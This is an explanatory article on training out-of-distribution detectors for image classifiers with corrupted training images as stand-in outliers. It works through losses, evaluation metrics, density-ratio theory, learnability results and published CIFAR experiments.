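# Training out-of-distribution detectors on corrupted images as stand-in outliers

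## How corrupted images are used to train a detector

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they assign every image to one of the classes they were trained on. A classifier with K classes uses a function called softmax to turn each image into K probabilities that add up to one, then returns the class with the highest probability. A network trained only on cats and dogs will therefore label a fox as a cat or a dog, and may well give that label a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed pure random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a mean confidence of 91%. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set,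 and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the premise behind such classifiers as the closed-set assumption, which is that every input will come from the same distribution as the training data.

Researchers cannot show the network every kind of unfamiliar image during training. The fox is unfamiliar because nobody thought to include it, and Salehi and colleagues call modelling all possible unknowns intractable. *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) adds that in most practical settings real examples of the unknown are either unavailable or cover a tiny fraction of what could turn up. Researchers therefore train on proxy outliers, examples that stand in for the unknown ones. The easiest way to get proxies is to make them from the training set itself. A program blurs each photograph,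 compresses it or adds noise, and the detector learns to tell the damaged copies from the originals. Researchers hope that a detector that has learned to reject a damaged cat will also reject an intact fox.

### A blurred cat and a sharp fox

Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts all other inputs as out-of-distribution (OOD), a very broad definition. For the cat-and-dog classifier, trained on sharp photographs, it includes both a blurred cat and a sharp fox, although only the cat has a correct label among the classifier's classes.

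The blurred cat is a case of covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given the input stays the same. The fox is a case of semantic shift, the appearance of a class absent from training. The model should make no prediction in this case, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes, and a blurred fox is far along both. A system trained without bicycles needs a semantic shift detector to flag them, and it also needs a covariate shift detector if it runs at night, when the objects are familiar but its accuracy may drop.

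Training on corrupted copies confuses covariate shift with semantic shift. The proxies are covariate-shifted cats and dogs, while the inputs the detector should catch are mostly foxes, a new class. Whether a blurred cat should count as OOD is also debatable; *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) treats flagging it as a mistake.

### What the corruptions do to an image

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Wide waves (low spatial frequencies) represent large areas such as sky or an animal's body, and narrow waves (high spatial frequencies) represent edges, fur and grain. The highest frequency a pixel grid can hold is half a cycle per pixel, a wave that alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so a corruption is often easiest to detect in the high ones.

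Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

x′(i, j) = clip( x(i, j) + ε(i, j) ), with each ε(i, j) drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²),

where "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. At σ = 0.1 a typical pixel moves by about 25 of the usual 255 brightness levels. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the spectra of many corrupted images and found the energy of this noise spread evenly over all frequencies. Relative to a photograph, then, noise adds mostly high frequencies.

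Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbourhood:

x′(i, j) = Σ w(u, v) · x(i − u, j − v), with w(u, v) proportional to exp( −(u² + v²) / 2s² ).

The sum runs over the offsets (u, v) around the pixel, the weights add up to one, and s sets the width of the blur in pixels. Blur multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by roughly exp(−2π²s²f²). With s = 1, a wave that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 95% of its strength, one that repeats every four pixels keeps 29%, and the fastest wave keeps less than 1%. Blur thus removes high frequencies and adds nothing. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) describes this as a weakening of features such as edges.

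A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites the 64 pixel values of each block as 64 weights on fixed wave patterns, from a flat patch to the finest checkerboard. The block is still recoverable at this point. Information is lost when the encoder divides each weight by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step size of 40, a weight of 50 rounds to 1 and is decoded as 40, while a weight of 13 rounds to 0. The step sizes are generally larger for finer patterns, and a lower quality setting increases them all. JPEG therefore mostly removes high frequencies, as blur does, and *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) groups its artifacts with motion blur and pixelation for this reason. It also adds some high frequencies, because the encoder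 rounds each block separately. Neighbouring blocks no longer meet smoothly, and a faint grid appears with a line every eight pixels.

Yin and colleagues found that other corruptions, such as fog and changes in contrast, have most of their energy in low frequencies. They also trained classifiers on photographs from ImageNet (a standard collection of everyday objects in 1,000 classes) after filtering out all but the high frequencies. The networks reached 50% accuracy, even though people could see almost nothing in these images. A network can therefore easily pick up traces of corruption that a person would overlook.

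Most later studies take their corruptions from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities, for a total of 75 corruptions. Four extra types are for validation.

| Group | The 15 types | Extra type |
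|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | saturation |

Gaussian blur, though a textbook example, is included only as an extra corruption. Severity varies widely, and corruptions at level 1 can be hard to notice. *SwordBench* (2026), a recent benchmark for methods that steer image representations, leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object.

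Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to test classifiers and advised against training on its corruptions, since a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. To train a detector, however, researchers run the same code over the training images and use the output as outliers. The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "Gaussian noise" image also has some compression. A detector trained on these files alongside untouched originals could in principle learn to detect the compression and ignore the noise.

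### Three losses

Here, p(c | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c on image x, and x′ is a proxy outlier. The three common training methods differ in what the network has to output on x′.

**Uniform predictions.** Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains the classifier to be right on familiar images and undecided on outliers. It minimises

mean of [ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · mean of [ −(1/K) Σ log p(c | x′) ],

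where y is the true class of x, the first mean runs over ID images, the second over proxies, and the sum over all K classes. The second term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output, and it is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. For the cat-and-dog classifier, an output of 50/50 on a proxy costs 0.69, and an output of 99/1 costs 2.31. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments. At test time the outlier score is the negative of the largest class probability, so a flat output gives a high score.

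Outlier exposure originally used real photographs from other collections as x′. Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021), in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, replaced these with images altered by the 75 ImageNet-C corruptions and changed the target. They reasoned that severe corruption destroys the object but mild corruption leaves it visible, so it makes little sense to use a uniform target for both. They ran an ordinary classifier on the training images under each corruption and recorded its accuracy a. An image with that corruption gets a target probability of a for its true class and (1 − a)/(K − 1) for each of the others, where K is the number of classes. With 100 classes and an accuracy of 60%, the targets are 0.6 and about 0.004. When accuracy falls to chance, a = 1/K, the target is uniform and the loss on that image is the same as in outlier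 exposure. For the detection score, they preferred the entropy of the output, −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), which uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest.

**A reject class.** Here the classifier gets an extra output, number K + 1, and all proxies carry that label. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues minimise

mean of [ −log p(y | x) ] + α · mean of [ −log p(K + 1 | x′) ],

with α = 1 and as many proxies as familiar images. To make a proxy they paste a rectangle from an image of one class into an image of another, a piece of dog into a cat for instance, and then corrupt the result. The outlier score of a new image is simply p(K + 1 | x). If the score stays under the threshold, the classifier answers with the most probable of the K real classes. An extra output has one advantage that is easy to see. Under outlier exposure, a familiar animal that could be either a cat or a dog produces the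 same flat output as an outlier, whereas a network with a reject class can at least in principle keep doubt between two known classes apart from novelty.

**A separate discriminator.** Both recipes above change the classifier. The alternative is to leave a finished network as it is and to train a small second network, g, on its internal activations, or features, φ(x). The discriminator g ends in a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the usual loss for such a two-way choice is

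mean of [ −log( 1 − g(φ(x)) ) ] + mean of [ −log g(φ(x′)) ].

The output g(φ(x)) is the outlier score. In *Noisy Inliers Make Great Outliers*, Wilson, Dayoub and colleagues (2022) built an outlier scorer for an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and names them. For each box, they collected 28,879 feature values from 64 layers. They then added noise to the image, collected the features of the same box again, and trained a three-layer network to distinguish the noisy features from the clean ones. The features need computing only once, and the object detector performs exactly as before because its weights never change.

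### How researchers score a detector

Every recipe ends in one number per image, and the user has to choose a threshold above which an image counts as OOD. Researchers report how well the numbers separate the two groups. Take 20 familiar images and four OOD images with these invented outlier scores:

- Familiar: eighteen images below 0.30, one at 0.45, one at 0.80.
- OOD: 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90.

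AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random familiar one. Pairing each of the 4 OOD images with each of the 20 familiar images gives 80 pairs. The OOD image at 0.40 scores higher than 18 familiar images, those at 0.60 and 0.70 score higher than 19 each, and the one at 0.90 scores higher than all 20. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 76 of the 80 pairs, an AUROC of 95%. Random guessing would give 50% on average.

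TNR at 95% TPR (true negative rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD images caught when the threshold lets 95% of familiar images, the "positives" in this name, pass. Here, 19 of the 20 familiar images must pass, so the threshold goes just above 0.45. Three of the four OOD images score above it (0.60, 0.70 and 0.90), which gives a TNR of 75%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar images. Here it is 25%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this convention, and so do Wilson and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, treat the OOD images as the positives. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers and then count the familiar images wrongly flagged. With only four outliers,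 the threshold has to catch them all, so it drops to just below 0.40, and two of the 20 familiar images are flagged. The same scores now give an FPR95 of 10%. FPR95 figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing which convention each paper follows.

### Where the idea came from

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline measure of familiarity, and in the same paper they trained an early discriminator on corrupted inputs. They trained a classifier together with a decoder that reconstructs the input, froze both, and added an "abnormality module" that learned to tell clean training examples from distorted ones. For handwritten digits, the distortions were blur, rotation and Gaussian noise. They tested the module on characters from other alphabets, printed letters, greyscale photographs and two kinds of pure noise. Its average AUROC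 was 100%, compared with 93% for the softmax baseline.

This is encouraging, since printed letters are neither blurred nor noisy. But handwritten digits on a blank background are so alike that nearly anything else is easy to tell apart from them, and the module also had access to the decoder's reconstruction error, so the corrupted examples may not be the only reason for the result. In a parallel experiment on speech, with artificial white, pink and brown noise as the distortions, average AUROC rose from 80% to 97%. Eight of the nine test sets were familiar speech with real background noise, which is a covariate shift. The ninth was Chinese speech from a different corpus, and the module had its lowest score on it, 90%.

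Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, gave the idea a rationale. Their inspiration was noise-contrastive estimation, an older statistical technique that fits a model by contrasting data with random noise. They conjectured that nobody needs to sample the whole space of unfamiliar inputs: if a model learns to be uncertain just outside the boundary of the training data, the uncertainty will spread outwards. Their loss adds to the ordinary fitting term a penalty for any prediction on x + ε that departs from a deliberately wide distribution, which is the same construction as outlier exposure with noised inputs as the proxies. An appendix gives a variant with an explicit OOD probability π(x) and the loss

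−log p(y | x) − log( 1 − π(x) ) − log π(x + ε).

Hafner and colleagues did not test their method on images. They predicted a one-dimensional curve and the delays of 700,000 flights, using eight variables per flight. When the model had to choose its own training examples, the noise term improved its predictions on unseen flights. It is doubtful how far this result carries over to images. Adding some noise to a flight's eight numbers still gives a plausible flight, but a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and adding independent noise to each produces grain, never a new object such as a fox. Hafner and colleagues left image classification to future work and suggested correlated noise for it.

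In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues tried noised images as stand-in outliers, found that they did not improve detection of new outliers, and built outlier exposure on real photographs instead. Techapanurak and colleagues revived the use of corrupted images in 2021, replacing the single kind of noise with all 75 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

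## What theory says such a detector can learn

A detector trained to tell corrupted cat images from intact ones will learn whatever lowers its training loss. For the separate discriminator, the simplest of the three recipes, a short calculation gives the function that minimizes this loss.

Let f(x) be the probability density of familiar images and q(x) that of the proxies, and suppose that training uses equal numbers of each. If the discriminator outputs g on an image x, the average loss at that point is proportional to

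−f(x) · log(1 − g) − q(x) · log g.

The derivative with respect to g is zero when f(x)/(1 − g) = q(x)/g. The best output and its log-odds are therefore

g(x) = q(x) / ( f(x) + q(x) ) and log( g(x) / (1 − g(x)) ) = log( q(x) / f(x) ).

Training on unequal numbers of clean and corrupted images only adds a constant to the log-odds, so the ranking of the images, and therefore the AUROC, doesn't change. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) derive the same solution in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* and note that it is the best possible score if the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers. This guarantee doesn't cover a detector trained on corrupted cat images and tested on foxes.

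Any factor that the densities of familiar images and proxies share cancels out of the ratio. Suppose an image consists of content a (what it shows) and fine detail h, and the corruption changes only the detail. Both densities then contain the factor f(a), and the ratio reduces to q(h | a) / f(h | a). If detail is also independent of content, the ratio does not depend on a.

### A worked example with two features

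Suppose an image consists of just two numbers, a and h. In familiar images they are independent, and each follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Noise leaves a alone and raises h, so the proxies have h from N(4, 1). The log-odds for "proxy" are

−(h − 4)²/2 + h²/2 = 4h − 8.

This expression does not contain a. The discriminator classifies an image as a proxy whenever h is above 2, and is almost perfect at its training task. The table gives its results on the proxies and on three invented novel classes, all with content near a = 6.

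| Test images | Fine detail h | AUROC | TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noised familiar images | N(4, 1) | 99.8% | 99% |
| Novel class, ordinary detail | N(0, 1) | 50% | 5% |
| Novel class, rough detail | N(2, 1) | 92% | 64% |
| Novel class, smooth detail | N(−2, 1) | 8% | below 0.1% |

The content, a, of the novel classes is six standard deviations from the familiar average, so a detector that used it would catch nearly all of them. The detector trained on proxies catches the rough class because that class resembles the proxies, but it does no better than chance on the ordinary class and ranks the smooth class as more normal than the training data.

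Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that scoring images by their density f(x) ranks them the same way as an ideal discriminator trained against uniform noise, in which every pixel is random. Such a ranking can be reversed. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (*Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, 2021) tested a density model of CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, on SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. Its AUROC was 8%, meaning that it usually rated the house numbers as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images. (The match with the table is a coincidence.) House numbers are mostly smooth, and some models trained without class labels even rate blurred images as more normal than sharp ones.

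A wider range of corruptions solves part of the problem. If half the proxies are noisy, with h from N(4, 1), and half are blurred, with h from N(−4, 1), the log-odds become log cosh(4h) − 8, which grows as h moves away from zero in either direction. The rough and smooth classes now both get an AUROC of about 86%, but the class with ordinary detail stays at 50%.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures of deep learning to shortcuts, which are cues that solve the training task but do not carry over to the task the model is meant for. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn easy features instead of the object's own features when the easy ones are enough to classify images correctly. Fine detail is such a cue, but the problem here is worse than usual. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them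 could have used the cow's shape, and better training might get it to do so. In the example above, however, content has no bearing on the training task, so only different proxies would help, not more data or a larger network.

### What changes when the classifier itself learns from the proxies

Bitterwolf and colleagues also work out the ideal solutions for the two recipes that alter the classifier. Write w(x) = f(x) / ( f(x) + q(x) ) for the probability that x is familiar. With a reject class, the ideal p(K + 1 | x) is 1 − w(x), which is exactly the discriminator's score. Outlier exposure is different. With equal numbers and λ = 1, the largest class probability is

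1/K + w(x) · [ max p(c | x, familiar) − 1/K ],

where the maximum is the confidence of an ideal classifier that knows only familiar images. Content therefore enters the score through the classifier's confidence.

This helps if the novel class confuses the classifier, but it can also do harm. Suppose cats have negative a and dogs have positive a in the two-feature example. The classifier would then label a novel animal at a = 6 as a dog, with more confidence than it labels most real dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is a general weakness of classifiers, because training rewards only features that separate the training classes. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect dogs by how far their features were from those of the training classes, the AUROC was 54%.

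Bitterwolf and colleagues found that detectors trained with each of these losses performed about equally well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, when the rest of the training was the same. The choice of proxies probably matters more than the choice of loss.

### The case for a tight boundary

The calculation above assumes an ideal discriminator and a clean division between content and detail, but neither assumption holds in practice. In photographs, content and detail are correlated. For example, gravel is rough and sky is smooth, so grain that is normal on gravel suggests corruption in a sky. The ratio q(h | a) / f(h | a) therefore depends on a, and a network can lower its loss by learning something about what the image shows.

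Corruption may also disturb the content a little. Suppose the noise in the example also adds a random number with standard deviation 0.5 to a. The log-odds then gain a term of 0.1a², and in theory the AUROC for the novel class with ordinary detail rises from 50% to 73%. However, fewer than one proxy in a million has a above 5.5, so a real network would have no training examples there. It would have to extrapolate the right curve from values of a near zero.

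Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue from geometry that proxies close to the familiar data can still be enough. The argument applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input. Inputs that share the same on-off pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and these polytopes together fill the input space. The boundary between two classes is straight within a polytope and can bend only where it enters another. A boundary that fits closely around a curved cluster of data therefore needs many small polytopes.

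Ji and colleagues connect this geometry to reliability. They bound the expected error in polytope i by

(average error on nearby training examples) + (1/Pᵢ) · √( log(2/δ) / 2N ),

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and Pᵢ measures how densely training examples populate the polytope and its surroundings. Where examples are sparse, Pᵢ is small and the bound is loose. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues infer that a detector needs many proxies immediately around each class, which corruption provides, and a thinner scatter between the classes, which they get by pasting patches of one image into another.

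They illustrated this on the half-moon data, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, using a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. They added up the areas of all polytopes that contained no familiar training points but were wholly or partly assigned to a familiar class by the network.

| Proxies | Area wrongly taken for familiar |
|---|---|
| None | 5.65 |
| Patch-mixing only | 8.20 |
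| Corruption only | 0.40 |
| Corruption, then patch-mixing | 5.66 |
| Patch-mixing, then corruption | 0.37 |

Corruption alone shrinks the area by a factor of 14, and mixing patches first adds very little. Corrupted copies therefore force a tight boundary in the plane. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues propose that the same happens with images, but they do not prove it.

### From two dimensions to 3,072

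In a plane, noise moves points in every direction, so a modest number of noisy copies can completely surround a crescent of training data. It is doubtful that this carries over to images. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, noise with σ = 0.1 moves a point about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5, but typically only 0.1 along any single direction, such as the one from a particular cat to a particular fox. If the pixel values of the two pictures typically differ by 0.25, the fox is about 14 away. The noisy copies therefore lie all around the cat without getting noticeably closer to the fox.

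Uniform noise works very well in the plane, but success in two dimensions is weak evidence that any kind of proxy will work on photographs. In *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on a similar pair of crescents, with uniformly scattered points as the proxies. Accuracy approached 100% as the training set grew to 15,000 points, though the unknown test points were also uniform, which made the task easier. In images, uniform noise looks like television static, and Bitterwolf and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a network to learn much about other classes by telling photographs from static.

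The half-moon measure of area also fails for images. Ji and colleagues report that the vast majority of test images fall in polytopes with no training examples, so the measure would count accepting an ordinary new photograph of a cat as a mistake. The areas also did not predict the results on images. On CIFAR-100, corrupting first and then mixing patches came within about one point of AUROC of corruption alone, despite the 14-fold difference in area. In another test by Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, a detector trained on photographs caught only 15% of sketches of the same kinds of objects at 95% TPR, although a tight boundary around photographs should have excluded most of them.

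### What the learnability theorems require

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study the broader question of when any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs. In their setting, the algorithm trains only on familiar examples, and each problem is a pair of distributions, one familiar and one OOD. A collection of problems is learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error on every problem in it as the training set grows.

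No single algorithm can learn every out-of-distribution detection problem. One obstacle is overlap, where the same image could come from either distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, an algorithm using fully connected networks can learn all the problems only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 different colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so a guarantee that holds as the training data grows without bound is little help in predicting what a detector will learn from 50,000 images.

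These theorems still apply to a detector that also trains on proxies, if a program makes the proxies from the familiar images. The corruption is then only a step inside the algorithm, and it adds no information about which OOD distribution the detector will be used on. The real photographs in the original version of outlier exposure do add such information.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a lack of overlap is not enough for learnability even under a weaker definition, which sets no limit in advance on how many examples the algorithm may draw. This is because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many problems. For example, an album of cats and dogs could come from a source that never contains foxes or from one that rarely does.

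Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results need an extra assumption. For example, detection is learnable if familiar and out-of-distribution inputs are more than some known distance τ apart, because the algorithm can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It is also learnable without such a gap if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density. Garov and Chaudhuri consider such assumptions plausible for many benchmarks, and think they may explain why detectors work better in practice than the impossibility results suggest.

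The gap assumption has little practical use for pixels, however, because two photographs of cats can be as far apart as a photograph of a cat and one of a fox. The algorithm would need an enormous number of cat photographs before new ones fell within τ of an old one. The gap may be more useful in the feature space of a well-trained network. Fang and colleagues also distinguish far-OOD inputs, which differ from familiar ones in both class and style, from near-OOD inputs, which resemble them. They regard far-OOD detection as learnable with a suitable network. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and whether a detector can learn to separate them is an open question.

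In their 2021 paper on open-set learning, the task of sorting familiar classes while assigning everything else to one "unknown" class, Fang and colleagues prove that the error can approach its minimum at a rate close to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. This is about as fast as in ordinary classification. They assume that some network in the class under study separates known from unknown perfectly. Their other assumption, coverage, is the one most directly relevant to proxies. It requires that any region with positive probability under the test distribution also have positive probability under the training mixture of familiar and auxiliary examples.

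Corrupted copies fail the coverage requirement in practice. Blurring or JPEG-compressing a picture of a cat never produces a sharp picture of a fox, so these corruptions leave the region of fox images empty. Gaussian noise meets the requirement in theory because it could turn any picture into any other, but the chance is so small that no real training set would contain an example. Fang and colleagues' own algorithm scatters the auxiliary points uniformly over the features of a trained classifier instead of over pixels. Coverage is easier there because there are far fewer features than pixels, but if the classifier gives a fox the same features as a cat, adding more points will not separate them.

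Poor coverage can weaken detection even when the proxies are real photographs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the reject class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In a separate test on ImageNet, they kept only the feature directions that worked best for detecting one collection of unfamiliar images, and detection of two others got worse.

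A detector trained on corrupted images will still do well on a test whenever the novel images happen to be rougher than the familiar ones, as in the 92% row of the first table. A different camera or resolution could be enough to cause this. How often novel classes are rougher than familiar ones depends on the datasets and has to be measured. Experiments are also needed to find out how a trained network will score content that appeared in neither the familiar images nor the proxies, because the density ratio does not determine this.

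## Experiments with classifiers trained on one corruption or on many

While developing outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the stand-in outliers that were easiest to make, training photographs with added noise. They trained the classifier to give uniform predictions on these noisy copies, but it "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and detected new kinds of outliers no better than before. Later in the paper they specify Gaussian noise and limit the finding to cases where the in-distribution data is complex, so it need not conflict with the earlier success on handwritten digits.

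The paper describes the experiment in two sentences, without a table of scores, the noise level or a list of test sets, but the result fits the density-ratio calculation. Grain is enough to tell a noisy photograph from a clean one, and a network can learn to detect it quickly. Once the network gives every class the same probability on grainy images, the outlier term of the loss is at its minimum (log 10, or 2.30, for ten classes). After that, the term hardly changes the network, and the score of a sharp photograph of a fox depends on the rest of the training.

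### What real photographs achieved

The same loss worked well with real photographs as the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues took them from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing any that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They trained a classifier normally for 100 passes through the data, then for 10 more with the outliers. They tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on eight kinds of unfamiliar input, including textures, scenes and house numbers. Average FPR95, here the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, and AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. For CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 62.7% to 38.5%.

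Training on real outliers helped even when the test inputs didn't resemble them. Training a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers cut its FPR95 on icons and emojis from 11.4% to 0.3%. But real outliers hardly helped when the novel classes were very close to the familiar ones. For a classifier of 365 scene types, tested on 69 other types, FPR95 was 87.3% without outlier training and 87.5% with it. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%.

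Variety among the outliers seems to matter. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with 10 CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, the area under its precision-recall curve (another summary of how well the scores separate the two groups) was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Each extra class also added 500 images, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But 50,000 pictures from the web collection worked almost as well as the whole collection, which suggests that quantity is not the main factor.

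Artificial images did worse here too. Hendrycks and colleagues tested outliers from a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic images, which they trained to produce images close to the classifier's decision boundary. Training on these images raised FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 32.3% to 37.3%, and further training on real outliers lowered it to 11.8%. They did use corrupted images to choose the weight λ without looking at the test sets, by checking their detectors on familiar photographs with speckle noise, inverted colours or shuffled patches.

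### The same corrupted images under two labels

Techapanurak and colleagues returned to corrupted images in 2021 with far more kinds of damage. In a preliminary experiment they trained the same 40-layer network on CIFAR-100 in four ways:

- on clean images only;
- on corrupted images with their true class labels, as a form of data augmentation;
- on equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, with uniform targets for the corrupted ones, as in outlier exposure;
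- on clean images and adversarial examples (images with small changes computed to fool a classifier), with uniform targets for the latter.

The corrupted images were made by applying one of ImageNet-C's 15 kinds of corruption at one of five severities, both chosen at random. The test sets were CIFAR-10, images of house numbers, images of food dishes, and several collections of scene and object images.

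Both networks trained on corrupted images detected novel inputs better than the network trained on clean images, but they classified less accurately. Using corrupted images as outliers lowered classification accuracy from 79.2% to 76.6%. Adversarial examples were less effective as outliers than corrupted images.

The network with uniform targets used the loss that had failed for Hendrycks and colleagues, which shows that this loss can work with corrupted images. The network with true labels never saw an image labelled as an outlier, but it still improved at detecting outliers. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing corrupted images, whatever their labels. A network that has to recognise a cat through blur, grain and fog may learn better features or become less confident in general. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

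Techapanurak and colleagues instead concluded from the lost accuracy that most corrupted images need a label somewhere between the true label and the uniform one.

### Graded labels

Their solution is the graded label described in the first section. The true class gets a target probability of aᵢ, an ordinary classifier's accuracy under corruption i, and the other classes share the rest equally. This target is a blend of the ordinary label and the uniform one. Writing s = (K·aᵢ − 1)/(K − 1), the loss on a corrupted image x′ is

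s · [ −log p(y | x′) ] + (1 − s) · [ −(1/K) Σ log p(c | x′) ],

which is s parts classification and 1 − s parts outlier exposure. Take 100 classes and a strong blur under which the ordinary classifier is right 25% of the time. The true class gets a target of 0.25, each other class gets 0.75/99, or about 0.0076, and s is 0.24. The blurred image counts as 24% cat and 76% outlier. The target has an entropy of 4.01, close to the maximum of 4.61 for a uniform distribution, so the network learns to give such an image a high outlier score.

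To spread the labels across the scale, the program draws a number between 1/K and 1 and applies whichever of the 75 corruptions has the accuracy nearest that number. Picking corruptions at random could produce far more labels at one end of the scale than at the other. The program corrupts one training image in five. Techapanurak and colleagues then train a network from scratch, which worked consistently better than continuing with the old one.

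The labels are still crude because every image with the same corruption gets the same aᵢ, even though a blur that makes a mouse unrecognisable may leave a zebra recognisable.

Graded labels removed the loss in accuracy. The CIFAR-100 network classified 79.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 79.3% for ordinary training and 76.6% for outlier exposure on real photographs. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on familiar images also fell from 10.7 to 4.8 percentage points, perhaps because the targets are measured accuracies.

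This network's detection results are below, as TNR at 95% TPR. "Cropped" test images are small pieces of larger photographs, and "resized" ones are whole photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

| Novel images (CIFAR-100 is familiar) | Ordinary training | Graded labels | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.4% | 14.4% | 18.0% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 42.9% | 87.4% | 47.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 22.0% | 96.7% | 66.1% |
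| iSUN (scenes) | 20.0% | 97.3% | 39.4% |
| LSUN (scenes), cropped | 22.3% | 97.4% | 68.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 22.9% | 98.4% | 43.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (objects), cropped | 25.7% | 98.5% | 32.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 23.4% | 98.4% | 27.3% |
| Average | 25.2% | 86.0% | 42.8% |

On average, detectors trained on corrupted copies of the training images did twice as well as those trained on real photographs, but the results varied by test set. On seven of the eight test sets, the detector caught between 87% and 98% of the novel images (the true negative rate, or TNR). On CIFAR-10 it caught only 14.4%, less than a network trained without corrupted images, and AUROC fell from 78.8% to 72.2%. A second network design showed the same pattern, with TNR on CIFAR-10 falling from 20.2% to 12.9%.

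CIFAR-10 is the test set most like the fox example. Its images look much like those in CIFAR-100 and differ mainly in their classes. The other test sets differ in more than their classes because they come from other collections, and several went through a faulty resizing step that a later section examines.

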